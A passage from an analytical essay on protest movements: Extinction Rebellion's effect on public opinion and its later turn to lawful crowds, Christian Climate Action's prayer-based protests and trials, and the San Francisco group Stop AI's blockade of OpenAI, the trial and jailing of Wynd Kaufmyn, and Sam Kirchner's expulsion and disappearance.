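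The figure helped with recruitment, because frightened people learned from it that they did not need to persuade a majority, but it was less useful for keeping members. Like the Committee of 100, the movement had led its members to expect ever larger crowds, and it had to find another reason to continue when the crowds stopped growing.

### Effects on public opinion

In a YouGov poll on 15 October 2019, two days before the Canning Town protest, 54 per cent of British adults opposed the movement's disruption of roads and public transport and 36 per cent supported it, according to doc.surf's *Extinction Rebellion*. But people who dislike a protest can still start to worry about its subject.

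Kountouris and Williams (2023), in *Do protests influence environmental attitudes*, tested whether Extinction Rebellion's April 2019 protest changed environmental attitudes, using a large household survey that happened to be under way at the time. They compared people who answered shortly before the protest began with those who answered shortly afterwards. The protest had no influence on when anyone was interviewed, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. The results suggest that environmental attitudes became somewhat stronger. This method cannot separate the protest's effect from that of other events in the same weeks, such as Greta Thunberg's visit to London and a BBC documentary on climate change by David Attenborough.

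Ben Kenward and Cameron Brick tried to address that problem in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*. They surveyed a representative sample of 832 people before, during and after the April protest, and found that concern about the environment rose. In a separate experiment, they showed 1,441 people different media reports about the protest. Reports by activists made people more dissatisfied with the government. Reports from some outlets made people more willing to join, while reports from others made them less willing. Opinion became slightly more polarised about the activists but not about the environment. The protest did little to convince people that ordinary citizens could change anything, or to increase support for a citizens' assembly.

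The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review* (2026) cites polls in which the share of Britons naming the environment among the country's top three issues rose from 17 to 29 per cent around the April protest. The fund pays for such protests, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its figures are consistent with the academic studies.

Studies of later protests have found similar results. Social Change Lab, which researches protest, commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each around the Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil protests of April 2022, and found no loss of support for climate policies. Vandeweerdt and a co-author collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years and tested a random sample of 100 on members of the public. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive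 effects* reports their preliminary results.

These studies mostly measure attitudes over days or weeks. They give good reason to doubt that disruption turns people against climate policy, and fairly strong evidence that the disruption in April 2019 made people more concerned. They do not show that greater concern led to lower emissions.

### From mass arrest to lawful crowds

The pandemic stopped large protests in 2020, and the movement never regained its earlier momentum. Members who wanted more disruption formed smaller groups, including Insulate Britain in 2021 and Just Stop Oil in 2022. Just Stop Oil was more centralised, and one activist who had belonged to both told Gardner that it at least did not pretend to be non-hierarchical.

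On 31 December 2022 Extinction Rebellion published a statement, "We Quit", announcing that it would temporarily stop using public disruption as a primary tactic and put "attendance over arrest and relationships over roadblocks". The following April it held a lawful four-day protest in London called The Big One, which more than 200 organisations supported. *Who Participated in the Big One* (Saunders, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 per cent of participants had never been to a climate demonstration before. But nearly two-thirds thought the protest had done little or nothing to make the government take climate change seriously. Carvalho and Gardner cite research which found that newspaper coverage of the movement did not become more favourable either.

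Parliament was meanwhile introducing much harsher penalties for disruption. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 created a statutory offence of public nuisance with a maximum sentence of ten years, and it allowed courts to jail people for obstructing a highway. The Public Order Act 2023 made it a crime to interfere with major infrastructure or to lock oneself to a person or object in a way that causes serious disruption. It also let courts restrict where repeat protesters go and whom they meet, even if they have not been convicted of a new offence.

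Most of the people arrested in April 2019 faced minor charges and small penalties. In 2023 a judge imprisoned two Just Stop Oil supporters for climbing a bridge at Dartford and closing it to traffic. Morgan Trowland received three years and Marcus Decker received two years and seven months. In July 2024 Hallam received five years and four others received four years each for planning to block the M25, the motorway around London. The Court of Appeal shortened all five of these sentences in March 2025, reducing Hallam's to four years. A retired teacher who could accept a fine and a criminal record might reasonably refuse to risk years in prison.

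Just Stop Oil held its last action on 26 April 2025. It said the government's 2024 policy change had met its original demand, an end to new oil and gas projects. The Labour Party had promised to issue no new licences even before it won that year's election, and nobody can say how much the protests contributed. Trials continued after that, and a jury convicted two supporters of public nuisance for climbing gantries over the M25 in 2022. The court set their sentencing for May 2026. The judge had let them argue that they had a reasonable excuse and present agreed facts about the climate. One defendant, Daniel Mifsud, told the court that he could not have explained to his son why he "knew the risks and chose to stay silent".

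Extinction Rebellion still exists, though its website listed only 230 British groups in May 2024. Since The Big One, it has combined lawful gatherings with smaller protests at companies that finance or insure fossil fuels, and it has joined marches against AI.

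## Christian Climate Action inside Extinction Rebellion

Christian Climate Action is a small British network of Christians who protest about climate change, sometimes by breaking the law. It existed before Extinction Rebellion, but since 2018 its members have called themselves the "Christians in Extinction Rebellion". They joined the movement's roadblocks, added their own prayers and stood trial beside people with no religion.

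### Origins among Christian peace activists

The Laudato Si' Research Institute's *Religion, Theology and Climate Change*, a report on six Christian organisations in Britain, dates Christian Climate Action to 2012, while Nita dates it to 2014. Some members had campaigned on the environment for much longer. Ruth Jarman told Church Times in *Ruth Jarman, climate activist* (2021) that she helped set up the Christian climate campaign Operation Noah in 2004.

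Others came from the peace movement. Martin Newell, a Catholic priest, belonged to the Catholic Worker, a pacifist movement that began in New York in 1933 and runs houses for homeless people. In 2000 he and another Catholic Worker damaged a lorry used to transport nuclear weapons at a British air base, and he spent several months in prison. They followed the example of Plowshares activists, who have hammered on weapons since 1980 and take their name from Isaiah's prophecy that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. Plowshares activists usually wait for the police to arrive, and few expect damaging one missile to bring about disarmament. Newell was therefore used to breaking the law for a cause that was unlikely to succeed soon.

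In November 2015, as the Paris climate talks opened, five members of Christian Climate Action painted whitewash on the energy department's building in London, and a court convicted them of criminal damage. Three years later the group threatened a "non-violent rebellion" unless the government met its demands by 12 November, according to Christian Today's *'We are crucifying God's earth'*. Extinction Rebellion began its own campaign of disruption in London that week.

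Extinction Rebellion has no official link with any faith, and nobody appointed Christian Climate Action to represent Christians in it. Any group that accepted the movement's principles could act in its name, so Christian Climate Action could join and keep its prayers without asking anyone else to say them. Its membership is hard to estimate. The Laudato Si' researchers received 92 survey responses from the group in 2023, which gives only a minimum for its size.

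### Prayer as protest

Extinction Rebellion's first long occupation of London began in April 2019, on the Monday of Holy Week, when Christians remember the events leading to Christ's death. The evening before, Rowan Williams, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, joined a vigil outside St Paul's Cathedral. Stefan Skrimshire, a scholar of religion who accompanied Christian Climate Action for much of that week, described the vigil for Religion in Public. Participants used prayers and songs from Christian, Jewish, Muslim, pagan and indigenous traditions. The vigil gave people who expected to break the law the next day a chance to prepare together.

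On Maundy Thursday, members of Christian Climate Action washed protesters' feet because Christ had washed his disciples' feet the night before he died. They said they wanted to "serve, nurture and bless" the activists. A protester who had spent four days on a road could appreciate this as care even if she did not consider it holy. Members also renewed their baptismal vows in a paddling pool. In these vows, Christians promise to reject evil and follow Christ, so members who repeated them at a protest could see risking arrest as part of keeping a promise they had already made.

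Some of Christian Climate Action's rites also blocked roads. In the Stations of the Cross, Christians traditionally walk between scenes from Christ's journey to his execution and pray at each one. The group walked between the blockades around Marble Arch instead, and said its final prayer sitting in a road near some police vehicles. When an officer asked the worshippers to move, one politely asked whether he could see that they were praying. Other protesters sat down with them, and the road stayed blocked.

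Jewish members of Extinction Rebellion held their Passover Seder, a ritual meal that commemorates the exodus from Egypt, in a road at Parliament Square. The police intervened, and the group moved to safer ground, joking about the Exodus. At Oxford Circus, a Muslim activist named Sara Zaltash explained the call to prayer to a crowd of about 400. She then sang it while police made arrests around her, and told the officers off for interrupting. Nobody had advertised her prayer as an event for believers, but many people touched their foreheads to the ground when she invited everyone to do so at the end.

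Skrimshire thought that rites like these were themselves protests and suited a movement whose members doubted it would succeed. He was taking part, so his account of the roadblock is not detached, but it supports the first claim. The prayers also made the police decide whether to interrupt worship, but they did not stop the arrests.

Christian Climate Action also held prayer vigils that lasted day and night. Members could take turns, and a vigil did not need a crowd or a confrontation with the police. Vigils were therefore easier to repeat than mass blockades, and the group could keep holding them after the movement's numbers fell.

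### The prosecution over the train at Shadwell

Shortly before 7 a.m. on 17 October 2019, Sue Parfitt, a 77-year-old Anglican priest, and Newell used a ladder to climb onto the roof of a train at Shadwell station in east London. They prayed there while Phil Kingston, an 83-year-old former university lecturer, glued his hand to the side of the train. Kingston's arrest was his thirteenth, according to a news report that News Sniffer archived.

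The train was one stop from Bank, in London's financial district. According to Extinction Rebellion's *Three XR Christians ACQUITTED for Shadwell DLR action*, the activists told the jury that a train speeding towards Bank represented business as usual carrying civilisation to destruction, and that setting off its emergency alarm was like raising the alarm about the climate. All three said their Christian faith had compelled them to act. Kingston was also thinking of his four grandchildren.

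They had chosen an above-ground station so that nobody would be trapped in a tunnel, and ten other activists stood on the platform to discourage violence. The protest lasted 77 minutes and delayed or cancelled 15 trains, according to ITV News' *XR activists who sat on train roof in 77-minute rush-hour protest cleared* (2022). Commuters at Canning Town dragged two activists off another train that morning.

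Most of Extinction Rebellion had opposed the plan. The group's *Today's tube action* (2019) reports that the planners announced it on the Tuesday and met "overwhelming opposition". A team that supported activists facing prison passed on the objections. Some of the planners withdrew, but the rest went ahead.

The movement's press release that morning did not mention this disagreement. In Extinction Rebellion's *‘GOVERNMENT PLEASE TELL THE TRUTH’* (2019), the activists apologised for the disruption and said they were acting from conscience and necessity. A spokesman said they had chosen the morning so that people could still get home to their families in the evening. A later statement admitted that the Shadwell protest was divisive but pointed out that those involved included a vicar, a grandfather and a former GP.

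Parfitt, Newell and Kingston stood trial at Inner London Crown Court in January 2022, charged with obstructing the railway. All three admitted stopping the train. *XR protestors cleared by jury in DLR trial* (2022), an account from their barrister's chambers, Garden Court Chambers, reports that they argued on human rights grounds that they had been exercising their freedoms of religion, expression and assembly. The jury had to decide whether a conviction would interfere with those freedoms more than was justified.

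Unlike the necessity defence, this did not require the defendants to show that stopping a train would prevent climate deaths. Judge Silas Reid asked the jurors whether they were sure that a conviction was "necessary in a democratic society" to protect public safety, order or other people's rights, according to Christian Today's *Jury clears Christian climate activists who climbed on top of train*. The prosecution and defence had also agreed on a statement that climate change was "a clear and imminent threat to human civilisation", so the jurors did not have to choose between rival experts.

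The Supreme Court had strengthened this kind of defence the year before, when it overturned the convictions of four people who had locked themselves together outside a London arms fair in 2017. Two of the judges wrote that society should tolerate some disruption from peaceful protest. Some of the four came from the same circle of Christian peace activists as Newell.

On 14 January 2022 the jury unanimously acquitted all three. Extinction Rebellion, many of whose members had tried to prevent the protest, praised "3 committed Christians" and said the real crime was the government's. The Jersey Evening Post reported that a Conservative MP called the protest "selfish" and wanted a review of the jury system. Parfitt told ITV News that the verdict showed the protest had been right. Newell said he would risk prison again but was no longer sure about disrupting public transport.

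English juries do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can say how much the defendants' faith mattered. Other juries were acquitting protesters at the time. One had cleared six Extinction Rebellion members the month before over a similar protest at Canary Wharf. Another had cleared four people over the toppling of a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston in Bristol nine days before this verdict, as The Independent's *Extinction Rebellion activists cleared by jury over rush-hour train protest* notes. The Bristol defendants had not appealed to religion, so protesters could evidently be acquitted without doing so.

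### What researchers have found

The Laudato Si’ report comes from a 2022–2025 project by researchers at Manchester and Oxford. They worked with Christian Climate Action, Operation Noah, the Catholic aid agency CAFOD and three church dioceses. They attended protests and meetings, collected 319 survey responses and interviewed 62 people, including 11 from Christian Climate Action.

Members of Christian Climate Action were the most willing to support serious disruption. About 74 per cent thought it was justified to occupy land or buildings, disrupt transport or interrupt energy supplies. The figure was 58 per cent in Operation Noah, 48 per cent in the Anglican diocese of Manchester, 20 per cent in the Anglican diocese of Oxford and 17 per cent in the Catholic diocese of Salford. These respondents were already involved in environmental work, so support among ordinary churchgoers is probably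 lower.

The researchers distinguish two ways Christians saw their role. "Climate stewards" looked after creation by changing their own habits and their churches' buildings. "Climate prophets", who were more common in Christian Climate Action and Operation Noah, told the powerful to change, as the biblical prophets had done. Many people were both. One member of Christian Climate Action approved of a scheme that helps churches become greener, but thought they also had to question the economic system.

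Nearly nine in ten people in the study said climate science had influenced their views, compared with about two-thirds who mentioned scripture. For most, faith was not the main source of their alarm. In interviews, many said they learned about the danger first and then asked what their religion required of them. They had much the same evidence as their secular colleagues, but Christianity gave them another reason to act on it.

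The survey also asked people which feelings best described their response to climate change. Members of Christian Climate Action and Operation Noah chose grief, rage and helplessness more often than people in the dioceses and CAFOD, and hope less often. This makes it unlikely that the activists kept going because their religion made them optimistic. Gilmour quotes Newell giving a different reason: "We don't only act because we think we can win." Newell wanted to bear witness to the truth and to stand with people who were suffering.

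Laura Gilmour, a Baptist chaplain, was a legal observer at protests during the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow, monitoring how police treated protesters. Her article uses what she saw to illustrate a theological argument and does not study a sample of activists. Members of Christian Climate Action joined an interfaith pilgrimage to Glasgow that covered 500 miles in 55 days. They also helped circle an office of the bank J.P. Morgan seven times to drums and whistles, imitating the biblical story in which the walls of Jericho fall.

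Gilmour argues that Jesus's instruction to turn the other cheek does not mean submission. In her reading, a person who offers the other cheek refuses both to hit back and to accept being treated as inferior, which gives the attacker a chance to reconsider. A protester who peacefully blocks a road and goes to court treats the state in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect, as Gilmour partly acknowledges, because Jesus was speaking to people who had been slapped themselves, whereas most climate activists in Glasgow were acting on behalf of others.

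Nita studied Christian Climate Action's vigils by attending protests and talking to activists. She found that the British climate movement at first opposed organised religion but gradually accepted Christian groups. In February 2020, Christian Climate Action and other green Christians placed children's coffins outside a meeting of the General Synod, the Church of England's governing assembly, and knelt to lay flowers for the future victims of climate change. The protesters were addressing both passers-by and their own Church.

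Nita counts such vigils as a success because the Church's main investment bodies announced in 2023 that they would sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The vigils may have helped, but the Synod had already voted in 2018 to divest by 2023 from companies that were not acting on the Paris agreement, and Operation Noah had been campaigning for years. Nita is also close to the groups she studies. *Climate 'COP-outs'*, an Open University blog post that appears to be hers, asks readers to consider supporting Christian Climate Action.

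### Respectability and stamina

Christian Climate Action brought Extinction Rebellion experienced activists, access to churches, and people willing to pray for strangers or wash their feet. In April 2023 the group and several large Christian charities held a service near Waterloo station for about 1,000 people. A former Archbishop of York helped lead them past Shell's headquarters to The Big One, a protest outside Parliament. Because the protest was lawful, Christians who would never have blocked a road could join the march.

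Joining Extinction Rebellion gave Christian Climate Action a much larger audience. In 2015, a few people whitewashing a wall had to attract attention by themselves. By 2019, the group could hold a service in the middle of an occupation that was on the national news. It also gained legal support, companions who were prepared for arrest, and a stronger position from which to criticise its members' own churches.

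Clergy probably made the movement look more respectable. Its spokespeople mentioned that a vicar had been at Shadwell, and headlines about Parfitt have usually included both her profession and her age. But the former midwife and the great-grandmother among the movement's defendants looked respectable without being clergy. The studies of Christian Climate Action did not test whether being a priest makes a protester look more respectable. Researchers could test this by showing people reports that are identical except for whether an elderly protester is a priest.

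Age could also explain much of the group's stamina. In the Laudato Si' survey, 77 per cent of its respondents were 55 or older. Retired people have time for a long trial and no employer to tell about a conviction. Sian Vaughan, the retired head teacher whom police arrested three times in 2019, gave her retirement as one reason for continuing and did not mention God.

Many of the Christians had also been activists before. Newell had been to prison and Jarman had campaigned for years. People who give up easily tend to leave long before their thirteenth arrest, so activists this experienced would probably persist whatever they believed.

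Parfitt fits this explanation less well, because she says God called her to the work in old age. A court convicted her in February 2020 of defying a police order to leave a protest. She joined Insulate Britain in blocking the M4 motorway in October 2021. A jury acquitted her of public nuisance, along with Jarman and another Christian, Benjamin Buse, according to Christian Today's *Three Christians found not guilty over Insulate Britain protest*.

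In 2023 Parfitt walked slowly over Waterloo Bridge on a Just Stop Oil march. Prosecutors charged her with interfering with key national infrastructure, a new offence punishable by up to a year in prison. The judge allowed each of the seven defendants twenty minutes to explain their motives. A jury acquitted her by a majority on 3 July 2026, when she was 84. In Christian Climate Action's *Priest, 84, Acquitted of Charges Over Fossil Fuel Protest* (2026), she says she believes people who can protest in this way are "being called to a deeper, more radical and more sacrificial way of life".

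Parfitt's explanation is credible as an account of her own motives, but it doesn't show whether she would have stopped without her faith. To find out, researchers would need to follow religious and secular activists of similar age, income and experience for several years and compare how many dropped out. The Manchester and Oxford project surveyed only Christians, and only once. Its results suggest that faith gives members a reason to continue without much hope, but they don't show that members continue longer than other activists.

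### Objections from Christians and secular activists

Christians who reject the lawbreaking can cite St Paul, who told the Romans to obey the governing authorities. Some reject all resistance. Gilmour mentions Tolstoy, who took Jesus's words about not resisting an evil person literally. Members of Christian Climate Action reply that they obey a higher law, as King did, and that the prophets also defied kings. But King could quote a law of God against segregation, while the Bible has no rule on how quickly a country should stop burning oil. A Christian can accept a duty to care for creation and still doubt that it requires her to break the law by sitting on a train.

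Another objection is that disruption can conflict with the duty to love one's neighbour. Christian activists often say that they act for the poor people who will suffer most from climate change, but a cleaner who cannot get to work because of a protest is also a neighbour. Newell's doubts about disrupting public transport suggest that he took this objection seriously.

Tim Hewes, a retired vicar in the group, sewed his lips together in 2021 to protest against the media's silence about the climate. Some Christian writers think nonviolence also forbids violence against oneself, and Gilmour says that by this standard activists should avoid acts like his. Gandhi also placed strict conditions on fasting, although he worried more about coercing others than about hurting himself.

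Secular activists have had their own reasons to be wary. Churches have often opposed causes that many of them support, and ACT UP protested at St Patrick's Cathedral over such opposition. Public prayer can also make unbelievers feel like outsiders at their own protest, especially when the speaker invites the whole crowd to take part. Extinction Rebellion mostly avoided this problem by keeping the rites voluntary and letting several traditions take turns. Gilmour, by contrast, worries that Christians will absorb the movement's secular aims and forget their own, and she recommends prayer partly to prevent this.

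### Protests against the Church and the government in 2025 and 2026

As Extinction Rebellion turned away from mass arrest, Christian Climate Action put more pressure on the Church of England. On 13 September 2025 its members protested at several cathedrals and abbeys under the slogan "Stop Crucifying Creation". Canterbury Cathedral welcomed them, and Winchester let them speak during a service.

Four members occupied the tower of Bath Abbey, hung a large banner from the top and asked to speak to the local bishop. They were Bill White, a retired vicar, and three lay people named Emma Ireland, Stephen Pritchard and Kate Chesterman. Abbey officials called the police, who threatened to carry them down a narrow spiral staircase. The four walked down so that nobody would get hurt, and the police arrested them. Feather (2026) reported in *Four people due in court this week following protest at Bath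 Abbey* that supporters planned a prayer vigil outside their first court hearing in January 2026.

The four defendants argued necessity at their trial in Bristol that July. Chesterman told the court that they had tried many times to get the Church to listen, and that if it spoke out, it could change public opinion, which could in turn change government policy. The defendants cited a report by actuaries and climate scientists which, they said, predicted more than two billion deaths from climate change by 2050. Even if the judge accepted that figure, the defence also required him to accept every step by which a banner on a church tower could change national policy. He rejected the defence, convicted all four of aggravated trespass, and ordered each to pay a £200 fine and £700 in costs and surcharge, according to Christian Climate Action's *CONVICTED* (2026).

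Pritchard said that if Jesus were alive he would turn over the tables in the abbey's gift shop. After the verdict, three supporters unfurled a banner in the public gallery, and one of them prayed aloud. That same month, the Archbishops of Canterbury and York published a document that described speaking and acting on environmental issues as "an essential part of following Jesus". The protesters and the Church's leaders therefore agreed on the duty to care for creation, but not on how to persuade others to do so.

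Clergy who break the law can also face discipline from their own Church. Under the Church of England's Clergy Discipline Measure 2003, a bishop could remove a priest from office after a prison sentence without a separate church trial. Retired priests have no parish to lose, though they still need a bishop's permission to lead services. This is another reason the clergy who take the greatest legal risks tend to be old.

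The group continued to hold vigils outside cathedrals whose banks finance fossil fuel companies, and Christian Climate Action's *Current Projects* says that several of the cathedrals are considering changing banks. In summer 2026, members took hundreds of paper roses to the Treasury to protest against Rosebank, a proposed oil field north-west of Shetland. The group's website now describes it as a community of Christians who support one another, and the description does not mention Extinction Rebellion.

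On 25 October 2026, after the government approved the Jackdaw gas field, Christian Climate Action members put up an imitation of a Banksy picture on the hoardings outside the energy department. This was nearly eleven years after the group's whitewash protest. James Grote, a 69-year-old Baptist minister, said his duty to care for people obliged him to speak out. Sue Hampton, a 70-year-old Quaker, told ICN that she had to do everything she could to stop Rosebank, "however ineffective it might be" (*Christian activists protest in Whitehall against climate vandalism*).

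## Stop AI and the AI hunger strikers

Stop AI is a small group in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members have locked the doors of an AI company because they believe the technology could soon kill everyone. Unlike Christian Climate Action, which joined a much larger movement and brought its own prayers, Stop AI began in 2024 with a handful of people and no tradition to draw on. Some of its members thought humanity might have only one to three years left.

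### A split over breaking the law

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI and does not allow its volunteers to break the law. Morgan (2026) reports in a profile of the movement for the magazine UnHerd that both men wanted to use civil disobedience, so they started Stop AI. Kirchner, who had worked as an electrical engineering technician and studied neuroscience, moved from Seattle. Reichstadter left two teenage children in Miami. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, most of the group's members once lived together in a house in West Oakland.

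Reichstadter was already an experienced activist. In 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to draw attention to climate change. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion.

Stop AI demands a permanent, binding international ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) and superintelligence (AI that surpasses them). A pause could end once researchers had shown that a system was safe, but Kirchner argued that nobody could ever prove that something smarter than us would stay safe forever. If he was right, no test result could justify resuming development, so the ban would have to be permanent.

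Stop AI takes much of its moral authority from experts, including people who run the companies it opposes. Members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the technology. He has put the chance that AI wipes us out at 20 per cent. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so the companies cannot easily dismiss the group's fear as ignorant. But these executives think the work should continue, and OpenAI says it is building general intelligence to benefit all of humanity. Their statement gave no date for the danger, so it does not support the belief that only a few years remain.

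Stop AI has stayed small. About 20 members, most wearing the group's red, came to a press conference at City Hall in June 2026. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* notes that no other news outlet attended.

Between October 2024 and February 2025, Stop AI members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI. On 22 February 2025, Reichstadter chained the front doors shut, claiming a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to life. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that they would put their bodies on the line to keep the company from building its AI. This was direct action in form, but the chain probably kept few people from work because it was a Saturday and the offices were closed.

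### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years, was one of the people sitting in front of the chained doors. She had met Reichstadter and Kirchner at a pro-Palestinian protest and started going to their meetings. The district attorney charged all three with trespassing and other misdemeanours.

None of the Stop AI defendants denied blocking the doors. They wanted a trial because, the group said, it would be the first time a jury of "normal people" considered the threat of extinction from AI. In November 2025 a defence investigator subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify, serving him on a theatre stage during a talk with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. The court threw out the subpoena in December at the request of Altman's lawyers. Kaufmyn, the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco, still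 hoped to reissue it when her trial opened in June 2026 after several postponements.

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. In California, a defendant who uses this defence must show that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also have believed, as a reasonable person would have, that the act was necessary. Kaufmyn had to explain how a chain on a closed office would help prevent human extinction, whereas the AIDS activists who gave out clean needles could point to the person each needle protected.

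Published accounts of the trial do not make clear how Judge Michael Begert ruled on this defence. Neither the prosecutors' announcement of the verdict nor the local report of the sentence mentions a ruling. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness for Kaufmyn, so the jury evidently heard something about the danger. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, the jurors were not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. But a judge can admit evidence of a defendant's motives and still refuse to let the jury acquit her on grounds of necessity.

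The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts, which were interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, welcomed the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026) also reports that police told the protesters they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

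That offer is the best argument for the prosecution, because Kaufmyn could have delivered the same message lawfully. It is weaker against someone who wanted to stop the company's work and not just comment on it, although on a Saturday she could do little more than comment. Kaufmyn argued that the executives know the danger and go ahead anyway, and said that she was "not the one that should be in jail", as Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reports.

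The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service, and she had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said the judge had dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Several later reports still listed the count among her convictions.

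Kaufmyn reported to jail on 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. She appears to be the first to have served a sentence, but Reichstadter was held in the same jail before her. Police arrested him in December 2025 for returning to OpenAI despite a court order, and he was still being held without bail the next day.

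Kaufmyn had said before the trial that she would accept the consequences and wanted to get the message out. Her jail sentence did that far better than the trial had. One local reporter had come to her press conference in June, but in August news outlets in Britain, Israel and the Arab world covered her imprisonment. Speaking from jail to the American news programme Democracy Now!, she warned that AI might eventually kill everyone and blamed it for surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and deaths in Gaza (Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*).

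Supporters called Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to a newspaper report reposted in Note's *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message*. Like Parks, she was willing to be punished, but she broke a law that she did not oppose, over a danger that onlookers had to take on trust. She more closely resembles Extinction Rebellion's retired defendants.

### Sam Kirchner's break with the group

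While the three defendants waited for their trial, Stop AI's members were arguing about how to describe the danger. They had carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All" and chanted "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". In the autumn of 2025 they elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. Hall felt obliged to warn people but thought those who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

Kirchner apparently saw the softer message as a retreat. Morgan reports that Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting in November, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. When the others refused, he allegedly hit Hall on the head several times. Hall says Kirchner told him "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him.

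A member then called the police to say that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies. On 21 November OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that authorities believed he had made. A judge issued a warrant for his arrest the same day because he had missed a court hearing over the blockades. The next day Stop AI published an account of the assault and said it feared he "might procure a weapon" to use against AI company employees, but that it still cared about him. Its members have also said they knew of no specific threat.

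Kirchner, who was 27, disappeared, and his bicycle and camping gear were missing from his house. He had not been found by late February 2026. In June, Gazetteer SF reported that nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he disappeared. At the press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch. She said they were worried about him and could all learn from their mistakes.

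Kirchner's friends said that he was under great stress and that the thought of AI harming his sister was consuming him. Kaufmyn could tell that he was depressed and wanted to help him, but found him guarded. Friends who live together, face the same trial and expect the same catastrophe may notice one another's distress quickly, but they may also have nobody to turn to who does not share it. The housemates in Oakland resembled an affinity group, but the Clamshell Alliance's affinity groups belonged to a larger body that trained them and could send help.

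Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, connected Kirchner's crisis with the movement's language and told other activists to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Kaufmyn also believes that anxiety about catastrophe drove Kirchner away. They knew him, so their view deserves some weight, but one case cannot show that apocalyptic beliefs lead to violence. Kaufmyn and Reichstadter held much the same beliefs and remained nonviolent. Kirchner had also just lost an argument about the direction of a group he had founded, and he was facing criminal charges.

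The case shows a weakness in Stop AI's original argument for nonviolence. Its website said nonviolent movements can reach their goals quickly when enough people cooperate. Stop AI had never attracted nearly enough people, so this purely strategic argument gave its members little reason to stay nonviolent if they thought time was running out. It is not publicly known whether Kirchner reasoned this way.

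The group's discipline was much better than its argument. It had no formal training programme on the scale of the Clamshell Alliance's, yet it expelled a co-founder who had lived with some of its members, called the police and told the public why. Members put the safety of the people they were protesting against ahead of loyalty to a friend. They also kept their promise of nonviolence credible, since AI company staff could hardly have believed it if Stop AI had kept quiet.

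### A vigil and a broader message

Stop AI's last public event of 2025 was a "Vigil for Humanity" at San Francisco City Hall. Members stood with lanterns as it grew dark. A speaker introduced the group and warned of extinction, then asked everyone to meditate and pray for the protection of every human life, including those of people who work at AI companies. The speaker said the group deeply disagreed with these people's work but that "their lives are sacred and important too".

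This reason for nonviolence differed from the one on the website. If the lives of AI researchers are sacred, a protester may not attack them even when peaceful protest is failing. The vigil also offered some reassurance to people who had recently been locked inside their offices, as Barbara Deming thought nonviolent activists should do for their opponents. Stop AI has no shared theology to explain what "sacred" means or whom anyone is praying to. The speaker invited people to meditate and pray, which left each of them to choose.

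Rituals work partly by repetition, so a single vigil cannot do what Gandhi's daily prayers or the Marys' series of funerals did. Stop AI's more regular practices are plainer. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) mentions a monthly protest, and members wear red and chant the group's name. There is little evidence of how much any of this means to them.

Kaufmyn told Morgan early in 2026 that some members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring the group, which was trying to build a stronger internal culture before reaching out to more people. Extinction Rebellion's regenerative culture was an obvious source of help after Kirchner's disappearance, although nobody has shown that it prevents burnout. Kaufmyn had also joined a leadership council, so the group no longer depended only on Hall or its founders.

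The council's members wanted Stop AI to become a wider coalition. They began to talk not only about extinction but also about autonomous weapons, surveillance, the resources AI consumes and the jobs it may replace. Kaufmyn said that they wanted to be honest about the stakes but did not want the message "to be all doom". A broader message may bring in people who find extinction implausible, and it gives existing members something to do besides wait for disaster. It may also make the group's purpose less clear, because the group still demands a permanent ban and someone who joins because of job losses may not want one.

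By June 2026 Stop AI had also begun demonstrating outside City Hall and shifting its attention from company executives to legislators. Kaufmyn said that legislators were "the ones that need to stop those companies", and hoped to win over the city's supervisors, especially one who had once attended her divorce party. This is a move from direct action towards asking an authority to act. San Francisco's supervisors cannot impose an international ban, but they are easier to meet than Altman, and the court had ordered Kaufmyn to keep away from his offices.

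### Fasting outside the companies

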